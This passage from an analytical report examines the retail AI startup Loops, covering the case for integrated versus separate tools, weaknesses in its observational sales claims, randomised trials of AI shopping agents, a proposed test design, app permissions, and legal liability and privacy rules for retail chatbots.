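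Respondents reported these losses themselves, and Patchworks benefits if they look large. The losses also concern retail systems in general. Patchworks' *The Hidden Cost of Poor Integration* links them to problems such as order errors, slow fulfilment and manual workarounds. A retailer that bought Loops would still have the order and stock software behind many of those problems.

Patchworks's product also points to a weakness in Loops's argument. If five tools from five suppliers all connect to a neutral layer like Patchworks's, they need five links, the same number as Loops's functions. A shared layer therefore reduces the number of links, but the retailer doesn't have to buy its AI tools from the company that provides the layer.

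Shop platforms can do part of this job too. *Unlocking Instant Search Intelligence With Loomi and Shopify Sidekick*, from the search supplier Bloomreach, describes connecting Bloomreach's product to Sidekick, Shopify's assistant for shop staff. Staff can then get information about search without leaving Shopify. The AI chipmaker NVIDIA makes a similar case for open systems that connect to a retailer's existing tools.

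A neutral layer can move a record from one tool to another, but someone still has to establish that "occasion" in the first tool means the same as "event" in the second. Loops presumably uses the same field names throughout its system.

### One store of product and customer facts

Separate tools often keep their own copies of the catalogue and update them at different times. Suppose the clothing shop cuts the price of its linen dress from $89 to $69 at noon. The assistant checks the price live and quotes $69, while the search tool, which copies the catalogue overnight, shows $89 until the next morning. The shopper can't tell which price she will pay. If the assistant and the search tool read the same record, they show the same price.

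The shared record can still be wrong. If each of five copies has a given fact right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). A single shared record with the same error rate is right 98% of the time. But in the other 2% of cases, such as when enrichment software mislabels the polyester dress as linen, all five functions repeat the mistake, and shoppers and staff see no contradiction that would alert them to it.

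Customer data is harder to combine. In the Amperity survey, 58% of respondents said their customer data was fragmented or incomplete, according to Chain Store Age. Amperity sells a product meant to fix this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

However, much of that data comes from tills, loyalty schemes and email lists, which Loops does not offer to replace. The retailer would have to connect them to Loops or leave them out. The core systems may also be poorly connected to one another. *Retailers lag on core system integration, survey finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 senior retail and brand leaders by the consultancy Retail Economics and PMC, which sells technology services to retailers. Among brands that sell directly to consumers, 70% had not fully integrated core systems such as tills, customer records and order management. If a shop's till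 and its website show different numbers of dresses in stock, an AI layer on top may use the wrong number.

### Do the functions improve one another?

Zorluoğlu's most ambitious claim is that the functions work better together. Better product records improve search, but a retailer can get this benefit from two suppliers if one's enrichment tool writes to the shop's ordinary catalogue and the other's search tool reads from it.

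A single system has a stronger advantage when the useful information isn't in the catalogue. An assistant gives better advice if it can see that the shopper has just searched for a beach wedding outfit and rejected everything over $100. A separate search supplier could pass this on, but it may have no ready-made way to do so and little reason to help a competitor's assistant. Loops controls both search and the assistant, so it can design how they share this information.

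No independent study appears to have compared one AI system with several separate tools in similar shops. An ordinary pilot wouldn't settle the question either, because if a retailer replaced an old keyword search with Loops and sales rose, the cause could simply be the better search engine. To measure the value of sharing data, the retailer could give every shopper the same search and the same assistant, but let the assistant see earlier searches for only a random half of them. If that half didn't get better answers or buy more, sharing the data would be adding little.

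### The case for separate tools

A retailer that buys separate tools can choose the best product for each task, and one company is unlikely to be best at everything. If five suppliers were equally good on average and chance decided which was best at each of five functions, the probability that the same supplier was best at all five would be 5 × (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 625. The real odds are better, because a company with good engineers is likely to do well in several functions. But Loops has 21 employees, according to a16z speedrun, or about four per function even if none work in sales or management. A search specialist of the same size can put most of its engineers on search.

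Even if a suite is slightly worse at each task than separate tools, that may not matter much to a small shop. The shop probably can't measure the difference between the best search engine and the third best, and it may have nobody to run five trials and manage five contracts. It has more to gain from a suite than a large retailer with its own engineers does.

Separate contracts also give the retailer more bargaining power. If the search supplier raises its price by 30%, the retailer can look for another one without changing its customer service tool. A retailer that relies on one supplier for everything has to accept the increase or replace several functions at once. A supplier can offer a discount for buying several functions together, but Loops has not published its prices for large retailers, so it's impossible to tell whether its bundle is cheaper.

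Retailers sometimes change search on its own. Wawlabs reports that the electronics chain Teknosa and the bookseller BKM, which had both used the free search program Solr, adopted Wawlabs' AI search within their existing shop platforms. These are a supplier's success stories, but they make it plausible that retailers can replace search without rebuilding the shop. In the Patchworks survey, retailers ranked flexibility above long-term cost reduction when choosing how to connect their systems, according to Home of Direct Commerce's *Retailers stuck in rebuild loop*. Patchworks has an interest in that result because it sells flexibility, and respondents may value flexibility more when answering a survey than when setting a budget.

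Several independent tools will have more failures between them than a single system, but they are less likely to all fail at once. If each tool works 99.5% of the time, it is down for about 44 hours a year. If search and customer service come from separate suppliers and fail independently, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year, but if they depend on the same system, they can be down together for the full 44 hours. A shop with five independent tools, however, would have at least one of them down for about 217 hours a year.

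The difference is smaller in practice, because separate suppliers often rent computers from the same cloud company or use the same language model, and a fault in either can stop them all. Loops could also build its functions so that search keeps running when the assistant fails. A careful retailer would keep a simple keyword search in reserve with either approach. That backup would not protect the retailer if Loops closed or dropped a product, which is a more serious risk with a company founded in 2025 than with an established supplier.

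### What the sale in modules changes

Küstür reports that Loops sells its products in modules, so a business can take one tool or more. This answers several of these objections. A retailer could start with search, keep its existing customer service software, and add the Loops assistant only if the search works well. It would keep some bargaining power and take on less risk at the start.

But a retailer that buys only search from Loops still has to connect it to its other suppliers' products, as it would with any specialist search tool. It may also end up with another copy of its product data, because Loops turns the catalogue into a knowledge graph of its own. The advantages Zorluoğlu describes appear only as the retailer adds modules, and each one makes Loops harder to leave.

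"One system" therefore seems to describe what a retailer can build up to, rather than what every Loops customer has. Loops's published examples fit this reading. Mavi uses search and shopping assistance, and A101 uses Loops to help shoppers navigate the catalogue and to assist them while they buy. Neither Ingham nor Salivio names a retailer that uses the whole range, from enrichment to try-on.

In Salivio's report, Fareed Mosavat of a16z speedrun points to "early customer expansion" as a sign that brands want a platform that handles more of the shopper's journey. He may mean that customers who bought one module later bought others, which would be good evidence for Loops's argument, or that they used the same module more or in more countries. Loops could clarify this by publishing how many modules its paying customers use and how that number changes after the first year.

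### A101 and Boyner

Loops and Wawlabs both list A101 as a customer. Wawlabs supplies it with AI Search, which handles long queries, spelling mistakes and product variants, and AI Browse, which creates category pages to match what shoppers want. Both products overlap with Loops' help in navigating the catalogue.

The dates don't show that Loops replaced Wawlabs at A101. The Wawlabs page was online by July 2025. A101 was not among the six customers Loops named in its December 2025 Business Wire release, but it appears in reports about Loops from October 2026. Wawlabs probably came first, although Loops may have been working with A101 earlier without permission to announce it. No source gives an end date for the Wawlabs contract.

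The two suppliers may also serve different parts of the business. Wawlabs describes its work for A101 as help with grocery shopping, while the Turkish report *Uluslararası Yatırımcılardan 3,5 Milyon Dolar Yatırım Aldı* (2026) names the Loops customer as A101 Ekstra. If A101 uses both, one of Loops's best-known customers has chosen several tools. A101 may instead have replaced Wawlabs with Loops, in which case it could later replace Loops too.

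The dates are clearer for the department store chain Boyner, which the same Turkish report lists as a Loops customer. In 2024, before Loops existed, Boyner's chief technology officer, Cihan Yildiz, described the company's AI work in a talk to an association of department stores. *The Boyner AI use case* (Mohandas du Ménil, 2025) summarises the talk. Boyner already had a tool that read product attributes from photographs and collected missing details from the web, an assistant that answered customers' questions on its website, and a chatbot that helped them choose gifts. It also transcribed calls to its call centre. Boyner developed some of its AI in-house and worked with outside partners, including Microsoft.

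Several of these tools do much the same work as Loops's enrichment and assistant functions. But Boyner was a Loops customer by October 2026, so it presumably found something missing in its existing tools. It is unclear from the reports which Loops modules Boyner uses, or whether they replaced its own tools or run alongside them.

Boyner had also combined four data warehouses, the large databases a company uses for analysis, into one platform for its AI projects. This supports Zorluoğlu's view that shared data is valuable. But Boyner did it before Loops existed and on its own platform, which different suppliers' tools could use. A retailer with enough engineers can do the same and still change suppliers, while a smaller one may have to rely on a company like Loops for both the shared data and the tools.

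## Do the published results show that Loops raises sales?

The results Loops has published don't show whether its software raises sales. Its best-known figure compares sessions that involved Loops with other sessions that may have been less likely to end in a purchase anyway. Most of its other figures have no baseline. Randomised experiments at other companies make it plausible that a tool like Loops raises sales, but probably by much less than Loops's figures suggest.

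### The A101 comparison

According to Ingham and Salivio, sessions involving Loops at A101 had about 83% higher purchase conversion than a "comparison segment". Both note that Loops called the result observational. An observational comparison uses groups that formed by themselves, such as shoppers who did and didn't use a tool, whereas a randomised test, or A/B test, assigns the tool to shoppers by chance.

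Ingham attributes the 83% figure to a comparison that Loops published. The press accounts don't include dates, the number of sessions or purchases, or either conversion rate. An increase from 1% to 1.83% and one from 6% to 11% would both be about 83%. Going from 6 purchases in 300 sessions to 11 in another 300 would also be an increase of about 83%, but that difference could easily be luck. Loops has handled "millions of shopper experiences" across its customers, so the A101 sample was probably much larger, but nobody outside the company can check.

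The accounts also don't define the two groups. A session "involving" Loops could mean that the shopper asked the assistant a question, typed into an AI search box, or merely saw results that Loops had ranked. The comparison group could be everyone else, including people who left after one page. It could also be shoppers who used an ordinary search box in the same week, which would be a much fairer comparison.

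It is also unclear what the comparison shoppers were using, since some may have had the rival AI search engine from Wawlabs. The figure may cover only A101 Ekstra, the customer named in *Uluslararası Yatırımcılardan 3,5 Milyon Dolar Yatırım Aldı*.

### How the gap could arise with no effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop has 10,000 sessions. In 2,000 of them the shopper has more or less decided to buy, and 10% of these sessions end in a purchase. In the other 8,000 the shopper is browsing, and 1% end in a purchase. The AI tool doesn't change whether anyone buys, but it is used in 45% of the ready buyers' sessions and 20% of the browsers' sessions.

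| Group | Sessions | Purchases | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready buyers who use the tool | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Browsers who use the tool | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
| **Everyone who uses it** | **2,500** | **106** | **4.24%** |
| Ready buyers who don't | 1,100 | 110 | 10% |
| Browsers who don't | 6,400 | 64 | 1% |
| **Everyone who doesn't** | **7,500** | **174** | **2.32%** |

The conversion rate is 83% higher for users than for non-users (4.24 / 2.32 ≈ 1.83), although the shop would have made the same 280 sales without the tool. The whole gap exists because ready buyers make up 36% of users but only about 15% of non-users.

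The same gap is compatible with a tool that works very well and with one that drives customers away:

| Ready buyers who use the tool | Browsers who use it | True effect on users' purchases | Gap the shop would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | None | 83% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% more | 83% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% fewer | 82% |

So the A101 figure doesn't show whether Loops raises sales. Selection can even make the tool look worse than it is, if the people who turn to an assistant are mostly those who can't find what they want. The same would happen if shoppers got good advice from Loops on Monday and bought on Tuesday in a session that didn't involve it.

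There is good evidence that users of shopping assistants differ from other customers. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. About 6% had tried its AI assistant. They spent 797 minutes logged in and made 150 searches, compared with 355 minutes and 67 searches for the rest. Using the assistant may have caused some of this difference, because the activity data extend past the date by which people had to have tried it to count as users. It is less likely to explain why 12.8% of members in the "Black Diamond" loyalty tier had tried the assistant, compared with only 4.7% of Silver members.

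Yan and colleagues also found large differences among users of the assistant. When shoppers moved back and forth between chat and hotel search, 43% of their shopping journeys ended in an order, compared with 18% when they only chatted. Journeys that combined chat and search lasted a median of 95 hours, against 19 hours for chat alone, so the shoppers who bought more often were probably more serious about planning a trip. Since both groups used the assistant, having it can't by itself explain the gap.

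A retailer can reduce the problem by comparing similar shoppers, or the same shopper at different times. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked people's web browsing after AI assistants had mentioned brands to them. Some assistants seemed to send more people to those brands than others did, but the differences were no longer statistically significant when the paper compared the same users across assistants. It attributes the original differences to which people chose each assistant. Even this method would not settle whether Loops raises sales at A101, because a shopper may use Loops mainly on days when she already plans to buy.

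### Pilots that became customers

The weight of Loops's 64% pilot figure depends partly on the number of pilots, which is unknown. If there were 25, then 16 converted. A result from so few cases is a rough guide to how the next pilots will go, and statisticians often express the uncertainty with a Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share that converted, n is the number of pilots, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows the result for three possible numbers of pilots.

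| Pilots | Converted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 64% | 35% to 85% |
| 25 | 16 | 64% | 45% to 80% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% | 50% to 76% |

The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, and the definition of a pilot could matter more. If 16 of 25 finished pilots converted while another 15 were still running, the share of all pilots that had converted would be 40%. Loops could also count a retailer as "paying" after one month on a cheap plan or only after it signs a yearly contract. Its Shopify app starts at $25 a month, and a shop might keep paying that without checking the results closely.

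The 64% is still some evidence, because a retailer that has tried the software knows more about it than an outsider does. But the retailer may have judged it by the same sort of comparison that produced the 83%. It may also have bought Loops to save on customer service staff rather than to raise sales. The share of customers who renew after a year would be better evidence, but most of Loops's customers can't have reached that point yet.

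### Sales and engagement

a16z speedrun, one of the investors, credits "Loops-powered experiences" with more than $10 million in sales. Its profile of the company doesn't give the period, the retailers' total sales, or the rule for deciding which sales to count. A common rule is to count every order from a shopper who used the tool. In the imaginary shop above, that rule would credit the tool with 106 sales when it had caused none.

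The extra sales could therefore be anywhere from zero to the full $10 million. If Loops had raised spending by 10% among the shoppers who used it, about $0.9 million would be new, and the retailers would have made the other $9.1 million anyway. The total is also modest for 70 customers and pilots. It averages about $143,000 each, though a few large retailers probably account for most of it.

In its December 2025 release on Business Wire, Loops claimed that brands using its system had up to 20 times higher engagement, more than 70% more sales per visitor, and up to 40% growth in total sales. Loops gave no sample, period or baseline for these figures.

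"Engagement" could mean clicks, messages or time on the site. If 0.1% of visitors used a shop's old chatbot and 2% used the new agent, engagement would be 20 times higher, but 98% of visitors still wouldn't be using the agent. "Up to" means the figure is the best result, so the typical brand may have seen far less.

The two sales figures are hard to reconcile if both cover all visitors. With the same number of visitors, a shop that earns 70% more from each one has 70% higher sales, but the highest growth in total sales that Loops reported was 40%. One shop could match both figures only if it lost about 18% of its visitors (1.4 / 1.7 ≈ 0.82). More likely, the 70% describes only visitors who used an agent, in which case it has the same selection problem as the A101 figure. The two numbers could also come from different brands.

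Inflation could also explain part of the 40%. Consumer prices in Türkiye rose by about 30% in 2025. If a brand's sales in lira grew by 40% over a year like that, its sales grew only about 8% after inflation (1.4 / 1.3 ≈ 1.08), and some of that growth might have come from advertising or new products. Inflation would matter much less if Loops measured growth over a few weeks or in another currency.

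The release's 99% figure for intent recognition is about sorting messages and doesn't directly measure sales. On its Shopify app store page, Loops promises higher conversion and larger orders, but the page shows no customer reviews to support or contradict this.

### What randomised experiments have found

The best evidence on tools like these comes from a large online marketplace that sells across borders. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, analysed seven randomised experiments that the marketplace ran between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the five authors worked for the company during the project and two others were its consultants. Five of the experiments have detailed sales data:

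| Use of generative AI | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 44,614 shoppers | +16.3% |
| Interpreting and translating search requests | Basic translation | 1,849,382 shoppers | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | The existing text, if any | 4,772,937 shoppers | +2.1% |
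| Marketing messages to phones | Messages written by staff | 13,715,528 shoppers | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Titles for Google adverts | The original titles | 1,244,016 products | −4.5% (not significant) |

"Not significant" means chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The other two experiments dealt with disputed card payments and live translation for customer service staff, and have no comparable sales figures.

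The chatbot is the closest match to Loops's assistant. It raised the conversion rate by 21.7%, about a quarter of the gap at A101, even though the control group got no help. Given the estimate's standard error, the true effect on sales was probably between 5% and 28%.

The chatbot experiment also included only shoppers who had asked for help. If such shoppers accounted for a tenth of a shop's sales, a 16.3% gain among them would raise total sales by only about 1.6%. Search affects far more people, so a 2.9% gain there can add more to total sales than the chatbot's 16.3% gain.

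The control group saw a message announcing "no service", which may have annoyed them and made the chatbot look more effective. Fang and colleagues partly address this with other comparisons. The chatbot alone did about as well as human staff. Shoppers who had the chatbot with human staff as a backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. A retailer that already has good customer service should probably expect a gain of less than 16.3%, and it has reason to keep its staff.

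The search experiment is relevant to Loops's planned expansion to Japan because it tested Japanese, along with Arabic and Polish. But the marketplace translated all requests into English before searching, and its old translations were poor. Some of the 2.9% must come from better translation, which a Japanese shop with a Japanese catalogue doesn't need. The description experiment also started from a weak baseline, since nearly half of the marketplace's own products had little or no text. Loops would help a retailer with missing or poor descriptions more than one that already writes good ones.

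Shoppers in these experiments bought more often but didn't spend significantly more per order. They didn't return more goods or leave worse ratings, and returns fell by 3.9% for products with AI-written descriptions. This somewhat eases the worry that a persuasive assistant sells people things they later regret.

New and less active customers gained the most, but at Ctrip the most active customers were the most likely to use the assistant. If both patterns hold at a shop like A101, the users in any comparison with non-users will mostly be people who would have bought anyway and whom the tool helps least.

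The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a newer trial of Javo, a more recent AI sales agent, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. Tannenbaum works for Javo's supplier. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got a human chat service instead.

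Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a 95% interval of 5.1% to 14.9%. This average includes visitors who never opened the chat, so it measures what a site owner gains from installing the agent. It is about a seventh of the "over 70% uplift in sales per visitor" in Loops's release, which is the natural comparison.

The calculation deducts refunds made up to 30 October, but the paper appeared in October, so some of the last refunds may be missing. The sites had also agreed to take part, and they skewed towards businesses whose customers ask many questions before buying, such as furniture shops and holiday rentals. Shoppers probably have fewer questions about everyday goods such as milk and detergent.

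Among visitors who sent a message, conversion was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, although both agents had the same chat window, product data and instructions. If the choice of model matters this much, Tannenbaum's result can't be assumed to apply to Loops, which hasn't described its models in detail. Javo performed almost the same as human staff, with 11.26% of its conversations and 11.20% of theirs leading to a purchase or similar outcome.

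Suppliers of search software publish tests too. Loop54, a search company unrelated to Loops, compared its engine with the existing one at the office supplies retailer Kontorsmagasinet, keeping the layout and filters the same. Over 35 days, conversion from visits with a search rose by 29% and the shop's online revenue rose by 13%. Suppliers have little reason to publish disappointing tests, so these numbers are probably higher than a typical customer would see. The choice of measure also matters a lot, since the rise in conversion among visits with a search was more than twice the rise in revenue for the whole shop.

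Based on these trials, a reasonable first guess is that Loops would raise a shop's revenue by between zero and about 10%, with the higher end more likely where the old search and customer service are bad. None of the trials tested several AI functions sharing the same information, so they can't show whether one system works better than several separate tools.

### A test that would settle the question

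A101 could measure what Loops adds by giving it to a random half of its online shoppers. The other half should keep the existing website, including its normal search, customer service and any tools from other suppliers. If those were removed, the test would not show how much Loops improves on what A101 already has.

A trial should randomly assign each shopper, rather than each session, to Loops or the old search. If each visit were assigned separately, a shopper might find a coffee machine with Loops on Monday and buy it through the old search on Tuesday, and the sale would count for the old search. In the Javo trial, the software used each visitor's identifier to assign them to a group and kept them there for the whole study. Customer accounts are better identifiers than browser cookies because a person who switches from phone to laptop gets a new cookie and may end up in the other group.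 Such mix-ups make the two groups more alike and hide part of any real effect.

The analysis should then count everyone in each group, whether or not they used Loops. This removes the selection problem, because random assignment puts about the same share of people who were already ready to buy in each group. Counting everyone also makes the result look smaller. If a fifth of shoppers used Loops and it raised their purchases by 83%, total purchases would rise by about 17%.

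If Loops enriches product data by rewriting the shop's catalogue, the control group sees the new descriptions too, and the comparison doesn't measure their effect. The marketplace that Fang and colleagues studied avoided this by showing the old and new descriptions of the same products to different shoppers. To do the same, A101 would have to keep both versions of its product records during the test and prevent the old search engine from using the new ones.

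#### Profit after returns

Revenue can rise while profit falls, so the main outcome should be profit per shopper after returns, discounts and the cost of Loops. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 shoppers normally spend $1,200, of which the shop keeps $300 after paying for the goods. Loops raises their net spending by 10%, so the shop keeps another $30. If Loops costs $20 for those shoppers, the shop is $10 better off. But if they also send back three more parcels, at $5 each to process, the shop loses $5 overall. Supermarkets have thin margins, so a sales gain that would cover the cost of Loops at a perfume shop might not cover it at A101.

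The retailer should record savings in customer service separately, since Loops could be worth buying for those alone. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a similar trial of sales agents. The trial would also track complaints, unsupported claims and products that don't suit the buyer, and people would assess the agents' advice without knowing which agent had given it. These checks would catch an assistant that sells more by exaggerating.

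#### How many shoppers and how long?

The necessary number of shoppers depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

shoppers, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who buy without and with the tool. If 2.8% of shoppers normally buy, as in the imaginary shop, the formula gives these numbers:

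| Increase in the share who buy | Shoppers in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15,000 |
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 3% | 614,000 |

Profit varies more than whether a visitor buys, so a test of profit needs larger groups. Loop54 ran a test on 200,000 visitors at the Swedish toy retailer Stor&Liten, which suggests that even a medium-sized shop can detect a 10% effect. Most small shops could not detect a 3% effect on their own, but Loops could pool results from many of them, as Javo did.

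A101 may not want to withhold a tool it believes in from half its customers. It could withhold it from 10% instead. Detecting a 10% increase would then take about 317,000 shoppers in total, rather than 114,000, but the supermarket would give up much less in sales if Loops works.

Eight weeks of shopping would be a sensible minimum, because that covers two monthly paydays and gives the novelty of a new assistant some time to wear off. The analysts should then wait at least another 30 days for returns. Most of the experiments by Fang and colleagues ran from one day to a few weeks, which is long enough to detect an immediate effect but not to show whether it lasts.

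Before starting, A101 should split its shoppers into two groups that both get the old website, and check that their results match. This check, called an A/A test, catches errors in how the software assigns shoppers or records sales. Two of the 100 sites in the Javo trial failed it.

A101 and Loops should also choose the main outcome and the end date in advance. If they checked the results every day and stopped at the first favorable one, they would often see an apparent effect even from a tool that does nothing. Someone without a stake in Loops should do the analysis, and the two companies should agree beforehand to publish it even if Loops makes no difference.

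## What does a retailer hand over, and who answers for mistakes?

The permissions in Loops' Shopify listing are the best public guide to what it can access in a shop. A retailer that installs the app lets it view shoppers' IP addresses, locations and browsers. The app can also edit customer records, products, orders, discounts, gift cards and checkout rules, though Loops may never use some of these permissions.

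### What the permissions are for

| How clear is the purpose? | Access | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Search and chat plainly need it | Product and stock records | Finding products, answering questions |
| | Website theme and scripts | Displaying the search box and chat window |
| | Orders from the last 60 days | Answering "Where is my parcel?" |
| | Analytics | Reporting sales to the retailer |
| Other sources suggest a reason | Editing customers | Recording who has unsubscribed |
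| | Marketing events | Crediting sales to the app |
| | Discounts | Mentioning current offers in chat |
| Loops gives no reason in the listing | Gift cards | Unknown |
| | Cart and checkout rules | Unknown |
| | Payment terms | Unknown |
| | Order edits and returns | Possibly service after a purchase |

The reasons in the middle group come from other sources. Loox, another Shopify app supplier, says it edits customer records because Shopify requires apps to report people who unsubscribe, and edits marketing events so that shops can see the revenue it brings in. The reason for discounts comes from Glood.ai's copy of the older Loops listing, which advertises automatic campaigns in chat.

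Gift card access is harder to explain, and riskier, because software that can issue gift cards can in effect create money. LoudCrowd, for example, whose software tracks sales by online creators, gives a reason for each permission in *Shopify app permissions* and needs gift card access only if the shop pays creators in gift cards.

Under Shopify's terms for developers, last updated in February 2026, an app may request only the minimum data it needs, so Loops should be able to give a purpose for all the data it requests. Developers must also describe how they use data in a contract or privacy policy, and name their service providers if a retailer asks. A retailer can use that right to find out which AI companies receive its customers' conversations.

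The 60-day limit on orders reduces the harm from a leak. Shopify separately reviews access to all past and future orders, according to its *App permissions and personal information*. The limit also means the assistant may not find the order when someone asks about a coffee machine bought last spring.

None of these rules protects a retailer whose shop runs on other software. Loops also works with platforms such as Akinon and WooCommerce. A chain with its own systems has to write similar terms into its contract.

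### The shared learning layer

Loops' planned "Agentic Network" could also use what the company's software learns in one shop to help that shop's competitors. Loops promised in the Business Wire release to protect each brand's data strictly, but didn't explain how.

The simplest method would be to share totals. Suppose two fashion retailers take part and the network reports 900 questions about linen trousers this month. A retailer that received 300 of them knows its rival received 600, which is a useful hint about demand. With 50 members, it could learn much less about any one rival from the total.

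Loops could instead train one model on every shop's conversations. The model would probably learn more, but models sometimes memorise pieces of their training text, which could include a customer's name. A third method, federated learning, trains a copy of the model at each shop and shares only the changes to the model's internal numbers. Researchers have reconstructed some training data from such changes. Adding random noise to the changes makes this harder, but also makes the model less accurate.

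Shopify's February 2026 terms restrict all three. Developers may not use a shop's data, even when aggregated, to train or improve AI without consent from Shopify or the shop. Shopify's *FAQ about updates to our Partner Program Agreement and API License* (2026) specifies that the consent must be explicit and written.

It is less clear whether a shop's consent is enough when the model will also serve other shops. A developer, Yash_Ranadive, asked Shopify about this on its forum in *Clarification needed on AI/ML restriction scope*. A staff member pointed to an earlier answer, which the developer found only partly helpful. Shopify allows itself more freedom. It told retailers that its own tools would use insights from millions of shops, but promised not to share one shop's customer data with another (Shopify, 2025).

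Before joining, a retailer would need to know which method Loops uses, whether direct competitors take part, whether it can opt out and still use the rest of the service, and what happens to its data if it leaves. Shopify's terms normally give developers 30 days to delete a shop's data after the shop uninstalls the app, but deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

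### Who answers for a wrong price or returns policy?

The clothing shop's assistant might tell a shopper that she has 60 days to return a dress when the limit is 14. Courts and regulators that have considered such mistakes have mostly held the business responsible to its customer, whoever built the software.

An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

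Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision came from a small claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so the case doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have helped. Moffatt also had to prove a loss caused by reasonable reliance on the chatbot, so a shopper who never wanted to return the dress would have no such claim.

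In a German case from 2026 that didn't depend on a customer's loss, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, whose chatbot had described the company's managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify called this an oversight and said it had dealt with the problem, but refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat the claims.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted an injunction. The court had no doubt that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial acts, according to *A chatbot gone astray*, an account by the law firm Härting. As of June the judgment was not final, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

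The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) likewise states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result, on quite different facts. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a general chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the promise didn't bind the developer. The user wasn't buying anything from the developer, whereas a retailer's AI assistant discusses goods the retailer is trying to sell.

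A shop may also have to honour false prices. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a British business whose chat assistant invented an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. English courts generally don't hold a seller to a price that the buyer knew was a mistake. But a shop would find it harder to refuse an invented discount of 15%, because it looks like any other offer.

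Mistakes can also spread beyond the shop's own website. *Trust is not enough* reports on a German Supreme Court case about a seller that sent product data to Google, which designed the adverts itself. Lower courts had cleared the seller, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for further proceedings. The case matters for Loops because the records Loops enriches also go to marketplaces.

The retailer may be able to recover its costs from Loops. Lucia Dorian of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects courts to place the risk first on the company using the AI, but thinks liability is more complicated when another company developed it. Shopify requires developers to accept responsibility for their apps in their contracts with shops, but a contract may still limit how much the developer owes. A supplier can also pay only what its funds and insurance allow, so a large retailer should ask a young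 company like Loops for proof of insurance.

### Privacy and disclosure rules

Turkish Law 6698 places the main duties on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which is normally the retailer. *KVKK Information*, the privacy notice of the Turkish fashion brand Divarese, names the company behind the shop as controller. Article 10 of the law requires controllers to tell people why they collect data, on what legal ground, and to whom they pass it, so a shop that adds Loops may have to update its notice.

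Since 2024, Turkish law has generally required a recognised safeguard for regular transfers of personal data abroad. One option is a standard contract, which the parties must file with the data protection authority within five working days of signing. The safeguard requirement may affect Loops's Turkish customers, because the developer named in the Shopify listing is a US company with an address in Michigan. Loops's public descriptions don't include the location of its servers.

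The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar division between the controller and the processor, a supplier that handles data on the controller's instructions. It can apply to a Turkish shop that sells to people in the EU. If Loops used customers' data for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use and need its own legal ground. The shared learning layer could have this effect, depending on its design.

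Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act adds a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm MME (2026). It falls on the system's provider, which would normally be Loops, but the retailer controls much of what shoppers see. Shops paying at least $120 a month can remove the "Powered by Loops AI" label from the chat window. A shop in the EU that does so should make sure another notice remains, including on WhatsApp.

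Gün reports that Loops plans to enter Japan. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires a business to supervise suppliers that handle its customers' data. If the supplier is abroad, the business generally needs each customer's consent, unless Japan recognises the supplier's country as having equivalent protection or the supplier commits to equivalent standards. Japan has recognised the EU and the UK but not the US or Türkiye, so Loops would probably need suitable contracts or a Japanese subsidiary that keeps the data in the country.

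### Shoppers' photographs

Virtual try-on also involves more personal data. Glossy reports that the try-on company DressX has an app that makes an "AI twin" from a selfie and basic details. Loops hasn't explained what its tool collects or how long it keeps the pictures.

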